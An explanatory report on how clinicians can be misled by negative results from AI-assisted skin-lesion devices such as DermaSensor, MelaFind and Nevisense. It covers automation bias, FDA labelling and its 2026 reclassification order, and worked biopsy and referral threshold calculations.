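# Clinical judgement and biopsy as the safeguard against false-negative results from diagnostic AI

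## What is a negative result from a diagnostic AI, and how does it come to be read as ruling out disease?

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses an image or measurement from a patient to assess whether a disease is present. Many of these tools return either a positive or a negative result, and some people who have the disease get a negative one. Manufacturers and regulators expect clinicians to catch these cases. The clinician should weigh the result against the rest of the examination and, if doubt remains, arrange a biopsy, the removal of tissue for a pathologist to examine under a microscope.

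In a typical case, a family doctor examines a 58-year-old man and is suspicious of a mole on his shoulder blade. It has an uneven border and is darker than his other moles, but it is not obviously cancer. The doctor touches a handheld probe called DermaSensor to the mole. The probe takes five recordings in a few seconds, and the screen shows "Monitor". If the recordings had looked more like those of a cancer, it would have shown "Investigate Further". The mole still looks suspicious, but the doctor now has a result that is evidence against cancer, and must choose between referring the man to a dermatologist and asking him to come back in a few months.

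In *Skin Cancer Detection, Simplified*, the manufacturer DermaSensor describes a "Monitor" result as a light pattern consistent with benign characteristics and advises clinicians to continue routine observation and apply clinical judgment. It adds that 97% of the lesions with this result were benign in the main study behind the device's US clearance. A hurried doctor could easily conclude that the mole is fine.

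### Three devices for suspicious skin lesions

DermaSensor had two predecessors on the US market, both for specialists.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2011) describes MelaFind, a device that photographs a pigmented lesion in ten bands of light, from blue to near infrared, and classifies it by how disorganised its structure is. Only dermatologists who had completed a training programme could use the device, and its monitor displayed either "MelaFind POSITIVE" or "MelaFind NEGATIVE".

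Nevisense, the device described in FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017), measures a lesion's electrical impedance, which is its resistance to alternating current, at various frequencies. It does this through an electrode with microscopic pins that enter the outermost layer of skin. Dermatologists use it on lesions they have not already decided to biopsy, and it displays a numerical score and a negative or positive reading.

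DermaSensor directs pulses of light at a lesion and analyses which colours bounce back. Boston University's *Innocent Mole or Skin Cancer?* traces this technique to a physicist on the university's faculty. Physicians who are not dermatologists may use the device on suspicious lesions in patients aged 40 and above. It displays either "Monitor", with no score, or "Investigate Further", with a score from 1 to 10.

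MelaFind has since left the market. Dermatology Times' *AI-Enabled Devices Equip PCPs to Provide Specialty Care* attributes this to its low specificity, which led to unnecessary biopsies. Nevisense was still on sale at the time of that article. The safeguard is affected by the change from dermatologists, who used the older devices, to family doctors, who use DermaSensor. A dermatologist who distrusts a negative reading can draw on years of examining moles and can usually take a biopsy in the same visit. A family doctor has less of that experience, and for most of them the practical alternative to trusting the device is a referral.

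All three are adjunctive devices, meaning their output is meant to add to a clinician's assessment and never to replace it. FDA now classifies MelaFind and Nevisense as "software-aided adjunctive diagnostic devices", a name it introduced in *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, the order that moved both device types to a lower risk class. The manufacturer states the limits on an adjunctive device in its instructions for use, the official document that covers how, on whom and by whom the device may be used, including its warnings.

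### What the accuracy figures describe

A false negative is a negative result in a patient or lesion that has the disease. To count false negatives, researchers compare results with a more reliable method of diagnosis, called the reference standard. For skin cancer, this is biopsy followed by histology, the microscopic study of the tissue. The FDA calls histology the gold standard for diagnosing melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, but it is imperfect. In the Nevisense trial, three pathologists re-examined the tissue, and a consensus board took over where they seriously disagreed. The investigators still excluded 44 lesions from the main analysis because the experts could not settle on a diagnosis.

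Two figures describe a test's accuracy against that standard. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that test positive, and specificity is the share of disease-free cases that test negative. Both give the likelihood of a result when the disease status is known, but the doctor with the word "Monitor" on the screen knows only the result. The relevant figure for that doctor is the negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct.

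Negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, depends on how common the disease is among the lesions tested as well as on the test itself. Suppose a hypothetical test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 50%. Among 1,000 lesions of which 100 are cancers, it misses 10 cancers and correctly clears 450 of the 900 harmless lesions, so 450 of its 460 negative results are correct, or about 98%. If 300 of the 1,000 lesions are cancers, the same test misses 30 and correctly clears 350 harmless lesions, and its negative predictive value falls to about 92%. A manufacturer's figure therefore holds for lesions like those in the manufacturer's study, and a doctor who tests only the most worrying moles should expect a larger share of negative results to be wrong.

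DermaSensor's sensitivity (96%) and negative predictive value (97%) are easy to confuse because the numbers are so close. The sensitivity means that about 4 in every 100 cancers in the study received the result "Monitor", while the negative predictive value means that about 3 in every 100 lesions with that result were cancers. Only the negative predictive value estimates the chance that the man's mole is cancer after a "Monitor" result, and only to the extent that his mole resembles those in the study.

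### Automation bias, complacency and omission errors

Early psychological research on the mistakes people tend to make when working with machines came largely from aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output in place of other available evidence. Automation complacency is reduced checking of a machine that is usually right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey found both tendencies in experts as well as novices.

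Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine did not raise an alert. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite evidence against it.

The classic demonstration is *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them also had an aid that prompted them whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on the map. The aid gave no prompt for 6 of 100 such events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, and students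 without it missed an average of 0.18. The gauges were always accurate and in plain view, and the experimenters had told the aided group so and warned them that the aid could fail.

Over all 100 events, though, the aided students did better, averaging 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The aid improved their overall performance but also made them miss things they would otherwise have caught. A diagnostic device could have the same effect even if doctors who use it perform well on average.

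It is less clear which kind of error a doctor commits by accepting a wrong "Monitor" from DermaSensor. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link incorrect advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. A wrong "Monitor" has features of both. The outcome is an omission, because a patient who needed a referral does not get one. But it comes about in the way commission errors do, because the device displayed a word that reads as advice and the doctor followed it against the evidence of the examination. Skitka also gave the aided students six opportunities for commission errors, and they made 3.92 on average. The rate among students doing a joystick task is a poor guide to the rate among physicians, but it gives no reason to think that an explicit "all clear" is safer than no message.

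Unlike doctors assessing moles, the students in the flight task had gauges they knew to be perfect, so relying on the aid over the gauges was plainly a mistake. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that errors that look like complacency may often come from complex decision-making under uncertainty, and that they vary with the case, the operator's skill and the machine's design. A family doctor who is unsure about moles and knows that the device did well in a trial has some reason to defer to it.

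A false negative is harder to discover than a false positive because a negative result can end the investigation. If the device shows "Investigate Further" on a harmless mole, the doctor refers the patient to a dermatologist, who looks again and may take a biopsy. The patient has a few weeks of worry and perhaps a small scar, but these checks reveal the mistake. If the device shows "Monitor" on a melanoma and the doctor accepts the result, nobody refers the patient and no pathologist examines the tissue. The mistake comes to light only if the mole changes and the patient notices and comes back, and by then the cancer has had time to grow. In its summary for MelaFind, FDA states that a false negative may delay diagnosis and treatment and allow the condition to worsen.

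Clinical trials can reveal a device's misses by biopsying every lesion. The MelaFind protocol allowed dermatologists to choose a three-month follow-up instead of a biopsy, but no site enrolled a lesion that way. Investigators biopsied every lesion in the study, so they could count the melanomas MelaFind missed. Ordinary practices don't biopsy every lesion, so a doctor may use a device for years, see biopsies confirm its correct positives, and hear about few or none of its misses. A doctor who judges the device by that record will probably trust it too much.

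### Three routes to the same mistake

A doctor may send a patient with melanoma home after misreading a statistic, using a diagnostic AI for a purpose it was not cleared for, or giving up a suspicion that the examination had justified. These mistakes can occur together in one consultation, but they need different remedies.

Doctors misread the statistic when they take "97% of negatives are correct" to mean "no cancer". The manufacturer's wording makes this mistake easy because it presents the figure as the likelihood that the lesion is benign. The figure is a fair description of the average lesion in the study, but a poor one of a particular mole that worries the doctor more than most. The display also makes the result easier to misread. According to DermaSensor, lesions with the lowest "Investigate Further" score, 1 out of 10, had a 6% likelihood of cancer, while lesions marked "Monitor"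 had a likelihood of about 3%. The first likelihood is only twice the second, yet "Investigate Further" sounds like a warning and "Monitor" like a dismissal. Since "Monitor" comes with no score, the doctor also cannot tell how close a mole came to being marked "Investigate Further".

A doctor can understand the statistic and still use the device as a rule-out test, one whose negative result makes disease so improbable that the clinician may stop looking. No regulator cleared DermaSensor for that use. Its indications for use allow it to assist a referral decision alongside the rest of the clinical assessment, but not to serve as the sole criterion for a diagnosis. The trade press has been less careful. Dermatology Times' *FDA Clears DermaSensor Device for Skin Cancer Detection* explains "Monitor" as meaning "there is no immediate need for a specialist referral". A practice that adopts this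 reading is using the device's result alone to decide who is referred, perhaps without anyone having chosen to do so.

The FDA notes that MelaFind's makers did not design it to detect pigmented skin cancers other than melanoma, and that dermatologists should rely on their own experience for those. A "MelaFind NEGATIVE" result on a pigmented basal cell carcinoma, a common and slower-growing skin cancer, could therefore be correct about melanoma even though the patient has cancer.

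The line between proper use and rule-out use is less clear than the label suggests. Doctors scan only lesions they already find suspicious, so a "Monitor" result always counts against an existing suspicion. Displaying it would have little point if it could never change a decision. Some patients whom the family doctor would have referred will therefore not be referred because of the result, and this is part of the device's purpose. Doctors misuse the result when they let it alone decide whether to refer.

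Dropping one's own suspicion is the hardest of these mistakes for a doctor to notice. The doctor knows that 3% is not zero and that the device is only an aid, but once it displays "Monitor", the uneven border begins to look like those of many harmless moles. Some loss of suspicion is right, because a negative result from a reasonably accurate test is evidence against cancer. The error, which is automation bias in the strict sense, is to lose more suspicion than the result justifies, so that the doctor no longer gives any weight to the border, the colour or the patient's remark that the mole is new. Complacency can do similar damage before the scan, if a doctor with a full waiting room expects the probe to settle the question and so looks less closely and does not ask how long the mole has been there.

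Clearer displays or explanations of the percentages could correct a misread statistic, and stricter labelling could discourage doctors from using a negative result to rule out disease. But it isn't clear that either would help a doctor who understands the statistic and the label and has still become less suspicious. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is a problem for a safeguard that consists largely of an instruction.

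## What do the instructions for use tell clinicians to do, and why do regulators rely on them?

Under the instructions for all three skin devices, the doctor must treat the result as one part of the examination. The instructions differ on which lesions the doctor may scan and what should follow a negative result. The table below compares the wording for MelaFind (FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, 2011), Nevisense (FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, 2017), and DermaSensor (DermaSensor's *Device label*, the manufacturer's published summary for clinicians).

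| | MelaFind | Nevisense | DermaSensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Dermatologists trained on the device | Dermatologists | Physicians who are not dermatologists |
| Decision it assists | Biopsy | Biopsy | Referral to a dermatologist |
| Lesions too suspicious to scan | Those with a clinical diagnosis of melanoma or likely melanoma | Clinically obvious melanoma, and lesions the dermatologist has already decided to biopsy | None listed |
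| Weight of the result | One element of the overall clinical assessment | One element of the overall clinical assessment | Used with the "totality" of clinically relevant information |
| Separate instruction for a negative result | Base the biopsy decision on the rest of the clinical context | None | None |

### Which lesions a doctor may scan

MelaFind's indications for use exclude moles that a dermatologist thinks are melanoma or likely to be. This protects the patients with the most alarming moles, because a negative reading can't then weaken the case for a biopsy. But the indications don't define "likely". In the device's main trial, dermatologists used the word for a 67% to 99% chance of melanoma and called anything from 34% to 66% "possible". A dermatologist who used that scale in practice could scan a mole they thought had a 50% chance of being melanoma.

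The rule for Nevisense is stricter. FDA states that dermatologists should not use the device on clinically obvious melanoma or on lesions they have already decided to biopsy. The dermatologist therefore has to decide first and measure only if still unsure, so a negative reading cannot cancel a biopsy that the examination had already justified. This guards against dismissing a firm suspicion better than any of the other instructions, but only if the dermatologist decides before seeing the score. According to HospiMedica's *AI-Enabled Platform Supports Clinical Decision-Making in Melanoma Detection*, a later label change allows physician assistants and medical assistants in dermatology clinics to take the measurement, but a dermatologist must still initiate the test.

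The evidence for Nevisense comes from a trial of lesions that physicians had already chosen to excise, which are the lesions this rule excludes. FDA acknowledges that melanoma may have been more common in the trial (13.7% of lesions) than in dermatologists' practices, and calculates that the negative predictive value would rise from 97.9% to 99.6% if only 3% of lesions were melanomas. That calculation assumes the device is equally accurate on lesions that dermatologists are undecided about and lesions they have already marked for removal. It may be less accurate on the undecided cases, because moles that are hard for a dermatologist to judge may also be harder for the device to classify.

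DermaSensor has no comparable exclusion. The family doctor must already find the lesion suspicious and must not use the device to confirm a diagnosis of skin cancer. The label summary includes no instruction to send an obvious melanoma straight to a dermatologist without a scan, though a careful reader might infer one. The doctor with the 58-year-old patient could properly scan the mole on his shoulder blade whether the suspicion was slight or strong.

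### What should follow a negative result

Of the three, only MelaFind has a separate instruction for each possible outcome. A positive lesion "should be considered for biopsy". For a negative lesion, the dermatologist should base the decision on "the remainder of the entire clinical context". If the device cannot produce a reading, the dermatologist should carefully re-evaluate the lesion for biopsy. This last instruction came from the trial, in which the device gave no reading for about 9% of lesions, and 18.7% of those were melanomas or other high-grade lesions.

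FDA seems to intend a negative reading to carry some weight, because its summary describes the reading as part of the assessment. But the same summary's wording on negative lesions refers to the remainder of the clinical context, which is everything except the reading. A dermatologist who followed that wording literally would give a negative result no weight.

Dermatologists using Nevisense should combine its output with clinical and historical signs of melanoma, whether the result is positive or negative. The label carries warnings for patients under 30 and for those with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the darkest on a six-point scale of how skin reacts to sunlight. In the trial, the device's sensitivity was only 57% in the youngest patients, but they had very few melanomas, so the true figure is uncertain.

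The DermaSensor label summary lists information a doctor should consider alongside the result, including the look of the lesion, the patient's exposure to ultraviolet light, and any personal or family history of skin cancer. It does not explain how to weigh these against each other, or what to do if the doctor remains suspicious after a "Monitor" result, which is the situation in which a false negative causes harm.

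For suspicious pigmented lesions in patients with skin types IV to VI, the label states that the decision to refer "should be primarily based on clinical concern". This is useful because it tells clinicians which should prevail, their own concern or the device's result. The manufacturer explains that it has less data on the device's sensitivity for melanoma in these patients. Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc. · QZS · Jan 12, 2024 · General, Plastic Surgery*, which reproduces FDA's summary of its decision on DermaSensor, reports that the main study included only 12 melanomas or severely atypical moles in this group. The device flagged 10 of them and the study physicians flagged 8. The label has no such clause for patients with lighter skin, who get most melanomas.

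DermaSensor's other material doesn't fill the gap. In a leaflet on its clinical studies, the company calls a false negative the more harmful of the two possible errors and acknowledges that a cancer may go unreferred as a result. It then reports the device's sensitivity, notes that pathologists also produce false negatives, and cites a reader study (an experiment on stored cases) in which physicians' missed referrals fell from 18.0% to 8.6% with the device. These facts may reassure a doctor about the device in general, but they are little help in deciding what to do about one worrying mole. Innolitics also lists two limitations from the FDA summary, that the device is not intended to replace biopsy or clinical decision making. Neither is an instruction, and a family doctor is usually deciding whether to refer the patient rather than whether to do a biopsy.

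A doctor who distrusts a "Monitor" result might scan the mole again. In a test on 64 lesions, a repeat scan agreed with a negative result only 46% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 60%). Most of the disagreement seems to have been about harmless lesions, since overall agreement on high-risk ones was 97%. The FDA called the repeatability of negative results low, judged it acceptable in light of the clinical studies, and noted that the labelling includes this information. The published label summary has no rule for a doctor who gets "Monitor" on one scan and "Investigate Further" on the next.

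### No label calls for a biopsy whatever the result

Neither the indications for MelaFind and Nevisense nor the DermaSensor label summary explicitly tells clinicians to biopsy every suspicious lesion regardless of the result. The closest statement is in the trade magazine Practical Dermatology, where *MelaFind in Practice* advises that if a dermatologist is worried without the device, "the better option is always to biopsy".

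The omission has a practical reason. Doctors may scan only lesions that are already suspicious, so such an instruction would leave nobody with a reason to buy the device. A manufacturer can, however, tell doctors to biopsy or refer any lesion they would have biopsied or referred without the device, and to scan only the rest. The Nevisense rule comes close to this. DermaSensor's label would need another sentence to match it. The device would then be useful mainly for finding cancers among lesions that family doctors were inclined to leave alone, and would no longer spare patients referrals that their doctors had already decided on.

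### How FDA came to accept wording as a remedy

FDA's outside advisers raised the problem of false negatives in November 2010, before any of these devices reached the US market, when the General and Plastic Surgery Devices Panel met to consider MelaFind. Panel members worried that a negative reading might lead a doctor not to biopsy a lesion that looked like melanoma, and that doctors without suitable training would choose the wrong lesions to scan. The panel voted 10 to 6 that the device was safe, 8 to 6 that it was effective, and 8 to 7, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks.

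George Elias, a melanoma specialist who voted with the majority, told Medical Xpress (2011) that the final decision was the dermatologist's responsibility. "This machine is there to help him, not replace him," he said. FDA took a similar position. After the meeting, the manufacturer rewrote the indications to limit the device to trained dermatologists and add the sentence on negative lesions. FDA concluded that the new wording had "mitigated" the risk that a negative reading would stop a biopsy.

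It argued that dermatologists would not scan lesions they had clinically diagnosed as suspicious for melanoma, and that a negative reading would not replace their judgement on the rest. The claim about suspicious lesions is hard to reconcile with the indications, which allow a dermatologist to scan a lesion only if it has at least one characteristic of melanoma. The claim about judgement is a prediction about how dermatologists will behave, and the summary contains no test of whether the new sentence changed anyone's decision to biopsy.

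The evidence for the device's benefit also depended partly on doctors acting on negative results. In the main trial, MelaFind had a specificity of 10.6%, against about 5% for the study dermatologists, and FDA counted this as a success. But a higher specificity spares patients unnecessary biopsies only if dermatologists don't biopsy some lesions with negative readings. If every dermatologist followed the label literally and gave a negative reading no weight, the device could help only by catching melanomas that dermatologists would otherwise have missed.

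In addition to the label's wording, FDA required the manufacturer, as a condition of approval, to run a study in ordinary use, recording how many MelaFind-negative lesions doctors biopsied and what the pathologists found. Patients whose lesions were scanned but not biopsied were to return after one year and again after two. Such a study could reveal misses that a practice would never notice, and FDA left open the possibility of revising the label based on longer-term data. When Nevisense came up for approval in 2017, FDA did not consult the panel, reasoning that the application substantially duplicated information the panel had already reviewed.

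### The order of March 2026

In March 2026 FDA issued a final order moving MelaFind, Nevisense and future devices of the same type from class III, the highest-risk class, to class II. The order took effect on April 24, 2026 and is codified as 21 CFR 878.1820. The manufacturer of a new device of this type no longer needs full premarket approval. It can instead show that the device is substantially equivalent to one FDA has already authorised and that it meets special controls, which are requirements on testing, labelling and surveillance for the whole type. FDA's standard examples of special controls include special labelling.

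In the order, FDA lists "overreliance on the device output" and using the output alone to decide how to manage a patient as examples of use error. The same heading covers scanning the wrong part of the body and using incompatible hardware. FDA mainly addresses this kind of error with a human factors assessment to show that the intended users can use the device correctly, labelling that explains each output and the risks of misinterpreting it, a description of the training users need, and a statement that the device is not a standalone diagnostic.

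Treating overreliance as a use error implies that the doctor departed from a correct procedure. That description fits a doctor who skips the examination and just reads the screen. It is less apt when a doctor examines the mole, takes the history and considers the result alongside both, but gives the result too much weight. That doctor has followed every listed step, and no label specifies how much to rely on the result.

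DermaSensor's human factors study showed that practitioners can understand the device's label. Fifteen primary care physicians and 15 other practitioners (physician assistants, nurse practitioners and registered nurses) took recordings from mock lesions and answered questions about what they had understood. All 30 could identify the indications and contraindications, and all knew that they should not use the device as the sole means of diagnosis. But the participants had no reason to fear that a mock lesion was cancer, so the study could not show whether a doctor would hold on to a well-founded suspicion after seeing "Monitor". Testing that would require experiments in which the device gives wrong results.

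The order does more to limit false negatives from the device itself. For lesions with a high potential to spread, such as melanoma, the manufacturer must demonstrate a sensitivity of at least 90% or give a clinical justification for a lower figure. It must also show that doctors characterise lesions more accurately with the device than without it. FDA can require surveillance after the device goes on sale, but may waive this if it finds the earlier data sufficient.

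A device that just reaches 90% still misses one such cancer in ten. Studies often include few melanomas, so it also matters how firmly a manufacturer must establish the figure. During the consultation, one commenter asked for the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 90%, but the codified text does not specify this. DermaSensor, which falls outside this order, would not have met that requirement. In patients aged 40 and above, it flagged 37 of 41 melanomas and severely atypical moles, a sensitivity of 90.2%. The confidence interval ran from 76.9% to 97.3%, so the true sensitivity could be well below 90%.

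At the end of the order is the list of what a label must contain:

- a summary of the testing, with sensitivity, specificity, confidence intervals and results for relevant subgroups
- a description of the patients whose data the manufacturer used to develop the algorithm
- the device's limitations, including groups in whom it may perform worse or has not been validated
- information for interpreting every output, and the risks of misinterpretation
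- a statement that the device is not a standalone diagnostic and is not for confirming a clinical diagnosis
- the qualifications and training a user needs
- warnings about exposure to light or other energy from the device
- instructions for maintenance and cleaning

The list does not require manufacturers to state what a doctor should do when a lesion still looks suspicious after a negative result. A label could meet every requirement and still omit this instruction, as DermaSensor's label summary does for most patients.

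### The 2022 panel and FDA's reply

FDA had consulted its panel again in July 2022, after proposing to move the devices to class II. Under US law, a device type can move to class II only if there is enough information to write special controls that provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Most panel members thought there was not enough. They wanted to know more about how the devices perform in real-world use, and some pointed to a potentially high risk from false negatives. Some members opposed the move altogether.

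FDA replied that it had enough evidence, citing the approval file for MelaFind, published research, and its own databases of recalls and device problem reports. It added that Congress allows special controls to be based on data from a single device, and that FDA can write them without data from real-world use. FDA did make some concessions to the panel, including the requirement for at least 90% sensitivity and the provisions on surveillance and on testing in different groups of patients.

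FDA's legal point is sound, but its databases are weak evidence on false negatives. A report reaches them only if somebody discovers a missed cancer and connects it with an earlier scan. That seldom happens in ordinary practice, so we would expect few reports whether misses are rare or just go undiscovered. The same problem affects a comment FDA received in support of the change. The commenter noted that doctors in Europe had used such devices widely for several years and was unaware of any meaningful harm.

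FDA also relied on the word "adjunctive". It argued that special controls were adequate partly because the devices were not for standalone use, which would carry greater risks. The panel had likewise advised that standalone devices should meet higher thresholds for sensitivity and specificity. The adjunctive wording therefore tells doctors not to rely on the result alone and also lowers the amount of evidence FDA asks of the manufacturer. If doctors rely on the result alone anyway, their patients depend on a device that was tested for a less demanding role. FDA has reason to take this possibility seriously, since it wrote to health care providers in 2022 to remind them of the limits on software that flags possible strokes.

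FDA relies on instructions for use partly because its powers are limited. It controls what a manufacturer may sell and claim, but generally not how a doctor treats a patient. It cannot order a biopsy, but it can define the use for which it judges a device safe and make the manufacturer print that definition on the label. In its MelaFind summary, FDA finds the device safe and effective "when used in accordance with the indications for use", which leaves the doctor responsible for any other use.

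### Whose judgement the label relies on

The order covers only devices for physicians trained in diagnosing and managing skin cancer. Some commenters asked FDA to include general practitioners as users, and others warned that untrained users would produce unacceptable rates of false results. FDA sided with the second group, stating that a trained clinician's assessment is important for the safe and effective use of this type of device.

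Yet two years earlier FDA had authorised DermaSensor for physicians who lack that training. It put the device in a separate category, 21 CFR 878.1830, and explained in the order that different types of skin lesion analyser may have different intended users. This is coherent, because a tool that would add little to a dermatologist's assessment might help a family doctor a lot. The manufacturer notes that FDA weighed the benefits and risks only for physicians who are not experts in skin cancer. Their alternative to the device is their own unaided judgement, which had a sensitivity of 83.0% in the main study, compared with 95.5% for the device.

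The same figures also give reason to doubt the safeguard. A device can help more when a doctor's judgement is less reliable, but telling that doctor to use clinical judgement when the device may be wrong then offers less protection. FDA partly addresses this by classifying DermaSensor as a "second-read" device, which the physician consults only after identifying a suspicious lesion. The doctor has therefore already formed a suspicion, but the label summary does not specify how much weight it should carry after a negative result.

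### Where warnings rank among risk controls

ISO 14971, the main international standard on risk management for medical devices, ranks warnings last among the ways to control a risk. Manufacturers should first make the design itself safe, then add protective measures to the device or its manufacturing process, and only then turn to safety information and, where appropriate, training. The EU Medical Device Regulation makes the same order a legal duty in its Annex I. It also requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error by accounting for the device's ergonomics and its users' knowledge and experience. ISO 14971 is used in the American system too, since Innolitics lists it among the standards behind DermaSensor's software documentation.

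By this ranking, the 2026 order is stronger on the device's own errors than on the doctor's response to them. The sensitivity requirement acts on design, because it forces the manufacturer to build a device that misses fewer cancers, whatever the doctor does with the result. To address overreliance, FDA mainly requires information and training, which rank last. Human factors testing can lead a manufacturer to improve a confusing screen, but it checks the design and does not itself protect patients. The order does not require protective measures such as software that makes doctors record their own opinion before it displays the result.

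FDA's best defence is that design alone cannot remove the risk. A manufacturer can reduce false negatives by setting the device to classify more lesions as positive, but this also produces more false alarms. MelaFind, which went almost as far as possible in this direction, caught 112 of 114 melanomas in the main analysis but classified nearly nine in ten of the other lesions as positive. Because a device that classified every lesion as positive would be useless, some false negatives will remain after the designers have done all they reasonably can. ISO 14971 allows manufacturers to use safety information for such risks, but it does not support relying on the label before trying practicable changes to the design or the display. Nothing in the order shows that FDA considered such changes as a remedy for overreliance and rejected them.

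The EU has since addressed automation bias by name. Article 14 of its AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They are now due to apply to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028.

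Article 14 goes further than the FDA order in requiring manufacturers to design for human oversight. But it requires only that users be able to remain aware of automation bias. The students in Skitka's flight experiment knew that their aid could fail, and this did not protect them from the bias.

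## When should a lesion be biopsied despite a negative result?

A doctor should biopsy a lesion despite a negative result if the remaining chance of cancer is high enough for the biopsy to do more good than harm on average. None of the three labels gives a figure for this threshold, but doctors can calculate one with the threshold model, a method from decision analysis that Pauker and Kassirer set out in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

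### The biopsy threshold

Suppose a lesion has probability p of being cancer. If it is cancer, a biopsy brings a net benefit B, mainly from earlier treatment. If it is benign, a biopsy does a net harm C, which includes the wound, the scar, the cost and the wait for the pathologist's report. A biopsy does more good than harm on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides and dividing by B + C gives

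p > C / (C + B)

The right-hand side is the biopsy threshold, which depends only on the ratio of B to C. If the benefit of sampling a cancer is 19 times the harm of sampling a benign lesion, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, the threshold is 1%. A negative result lowers p but leaves the threshold unchanged, so the doctor has to judge whether p has fallen below it.

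B is the advantage of a biopsy now over whatever the doctor would otherwise do. A biopsy now gains less if the patient will reliably return in three months, so the threshold is higher than for a patient who may never come back. B also depends on the type of cancer. Melanoma is more likely to spread and to kill than basal cell carcinoma, so a 3% chance of melanoma can justify a biopsy when the same chance of basal cell carcinoma would not.

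### What "Monitor" does to the probability of cancer

The best data on DermaSensor come from DERM-SUCCESS, the main study behind its US clearance. Primary care physicians at 22 sites in the United States and Australia enrolled 1,005 patients with lesions that looked like possible skin cancer. The physicians scanned every lesion without seeing the result and then biopsied it. The counts below come from the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces. The study's 224 cancers include 19 highly atypical moles, which the investigators grouped with melanoma.

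| | Cancer | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Investigate Further" | 214 | 1,074 | 1,288 |
| "Monitor" | 10 | 281 | 291 |
| Total | 224 | 1,355 | 1,579 |

The device flagged 214 of 224 cancers (95.5% sensitivity) and marked 281 of 1,355 benign lesions "Monitor" (20.7% specificity). The average lesion had a 14.2% chance of being cancer before the scan, compared with 3.4% (10 of 291) for lesions marked "Monitor".

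For a lesion that is more or less suspicious than the average, the doctor needs the negative likelihood ratio, the factor by which a negative result multiplies the odds of disease. It equals (1 − sensitivity) / specificity, which here is 0.045 / 0.207, or about 0.22. Odds are the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. A lesion with a 30% chance of cancer has odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 0.22 gives odds of about 0.093, which is a probability of 8.5%. The same calculation for other starting points, and for a positive result, gives these figures:

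| Chance of cancer before the scan | After "Monitor" | After "Investigate Further" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| 14% | 3.4% | 16.4% |
| 30% | 8.5% | 34.0% |
| 50% | 17.9% | 54.6% |

Suppose that, before seeing the device's result, the family doctor put the chance that the mole on the 58-year-old man's shoulder blade was cancer at 30%. A negative result ("Monitor") lowers that chance to 8.5%, which is still well above the manufacturer's 3% for the average lesion. If the doctor's initial estimate were 50%, the chance of cancer after a negative result would be nearly one in five.

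"Investigate Further" hardly changes the probability of cancer, because the device displayed it for four out of five lesions. The accompanying score is more informative. About 40% of lesions with scores of 8 to 10 were cancers, according to DermaSensor's *Clinical Compendium 2025* (2025). Innolitics lists 7 cancers among the 213 lesions that scored 2 (3.3%), practically the same rate as for "Monitor".

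### Thresholds for referral and for biopsy

The same formula applies to referral, the decision that DermaSensor assists, but C and B have different values than for a biopsy. Referring a patient with a harmless mole uses an appointment and causes some worry, but the dermatologist will often recognise the mole as harmless without a biopsy. A needless referral therefore usually harms the patient less than a needless biopsy, so the referral threshold should usually be lower. A family doctor can be right to refer a lesion even if the dermatologist rightly decides not to biopsy it. Long waiting lists bring the two thresholds closer together, because every needless referral delays somebody else's appointment.

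England has an explicit referral threshold. Family doctors there follow *Suspected cancer* (NG12), a guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance for the health service. The guideline committee recommended urgent referral for symptoms with a positive predictive value of at least 3%, meaning that at least 3 in 100 people with those symptoms have cancer. According to NICE, few recommendations in the previous guideline corresponded to a value below 5%. The committee wanted a lower threshold to improve diagnosis, and settled on 3% after considering the financial cost and clinical drawbacks of referring more people. NICE has since called the figure a consensus and the approach pragmatic. The committee did not calculate it from values of B and C, but a doctor who uses the 3% threshold is in effect treating the benefit of urgently referring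 someone with cancer as about 32 times the harm of a needless referral.

Lesions marked "Monitor" had an average cancer risk of 3.4%, slightly above the 3% threshold. The comparison is rough, though, because two of the ten missed cancers were basal cell carcinomas. NICE normally recommends non-urgent referral for these, and the committee did not apply the 3% rule to routine referrals. Another was a highly atypical mole. Without these three, the device missed seven melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas among 291 negatives, or 2.4%. Ten cancers are also too few to show whether the true average is above or below 3%, since a simple 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 6%.

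NICE gives doctors a checklist for suspicious pigmented lesions rather than asking them to estimate a probability for each mole. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour score two points each, while a diameter of at least 7 mm, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score one point each. A score of 3 leads to urgent referral. The man's mole would get two points for its uneven border, and a third if it measured 7 mm across. The checklist has no entry for a device's result, so an English doctor who followed it would refer him at a score of 3 even if the probe showed "Monitor".

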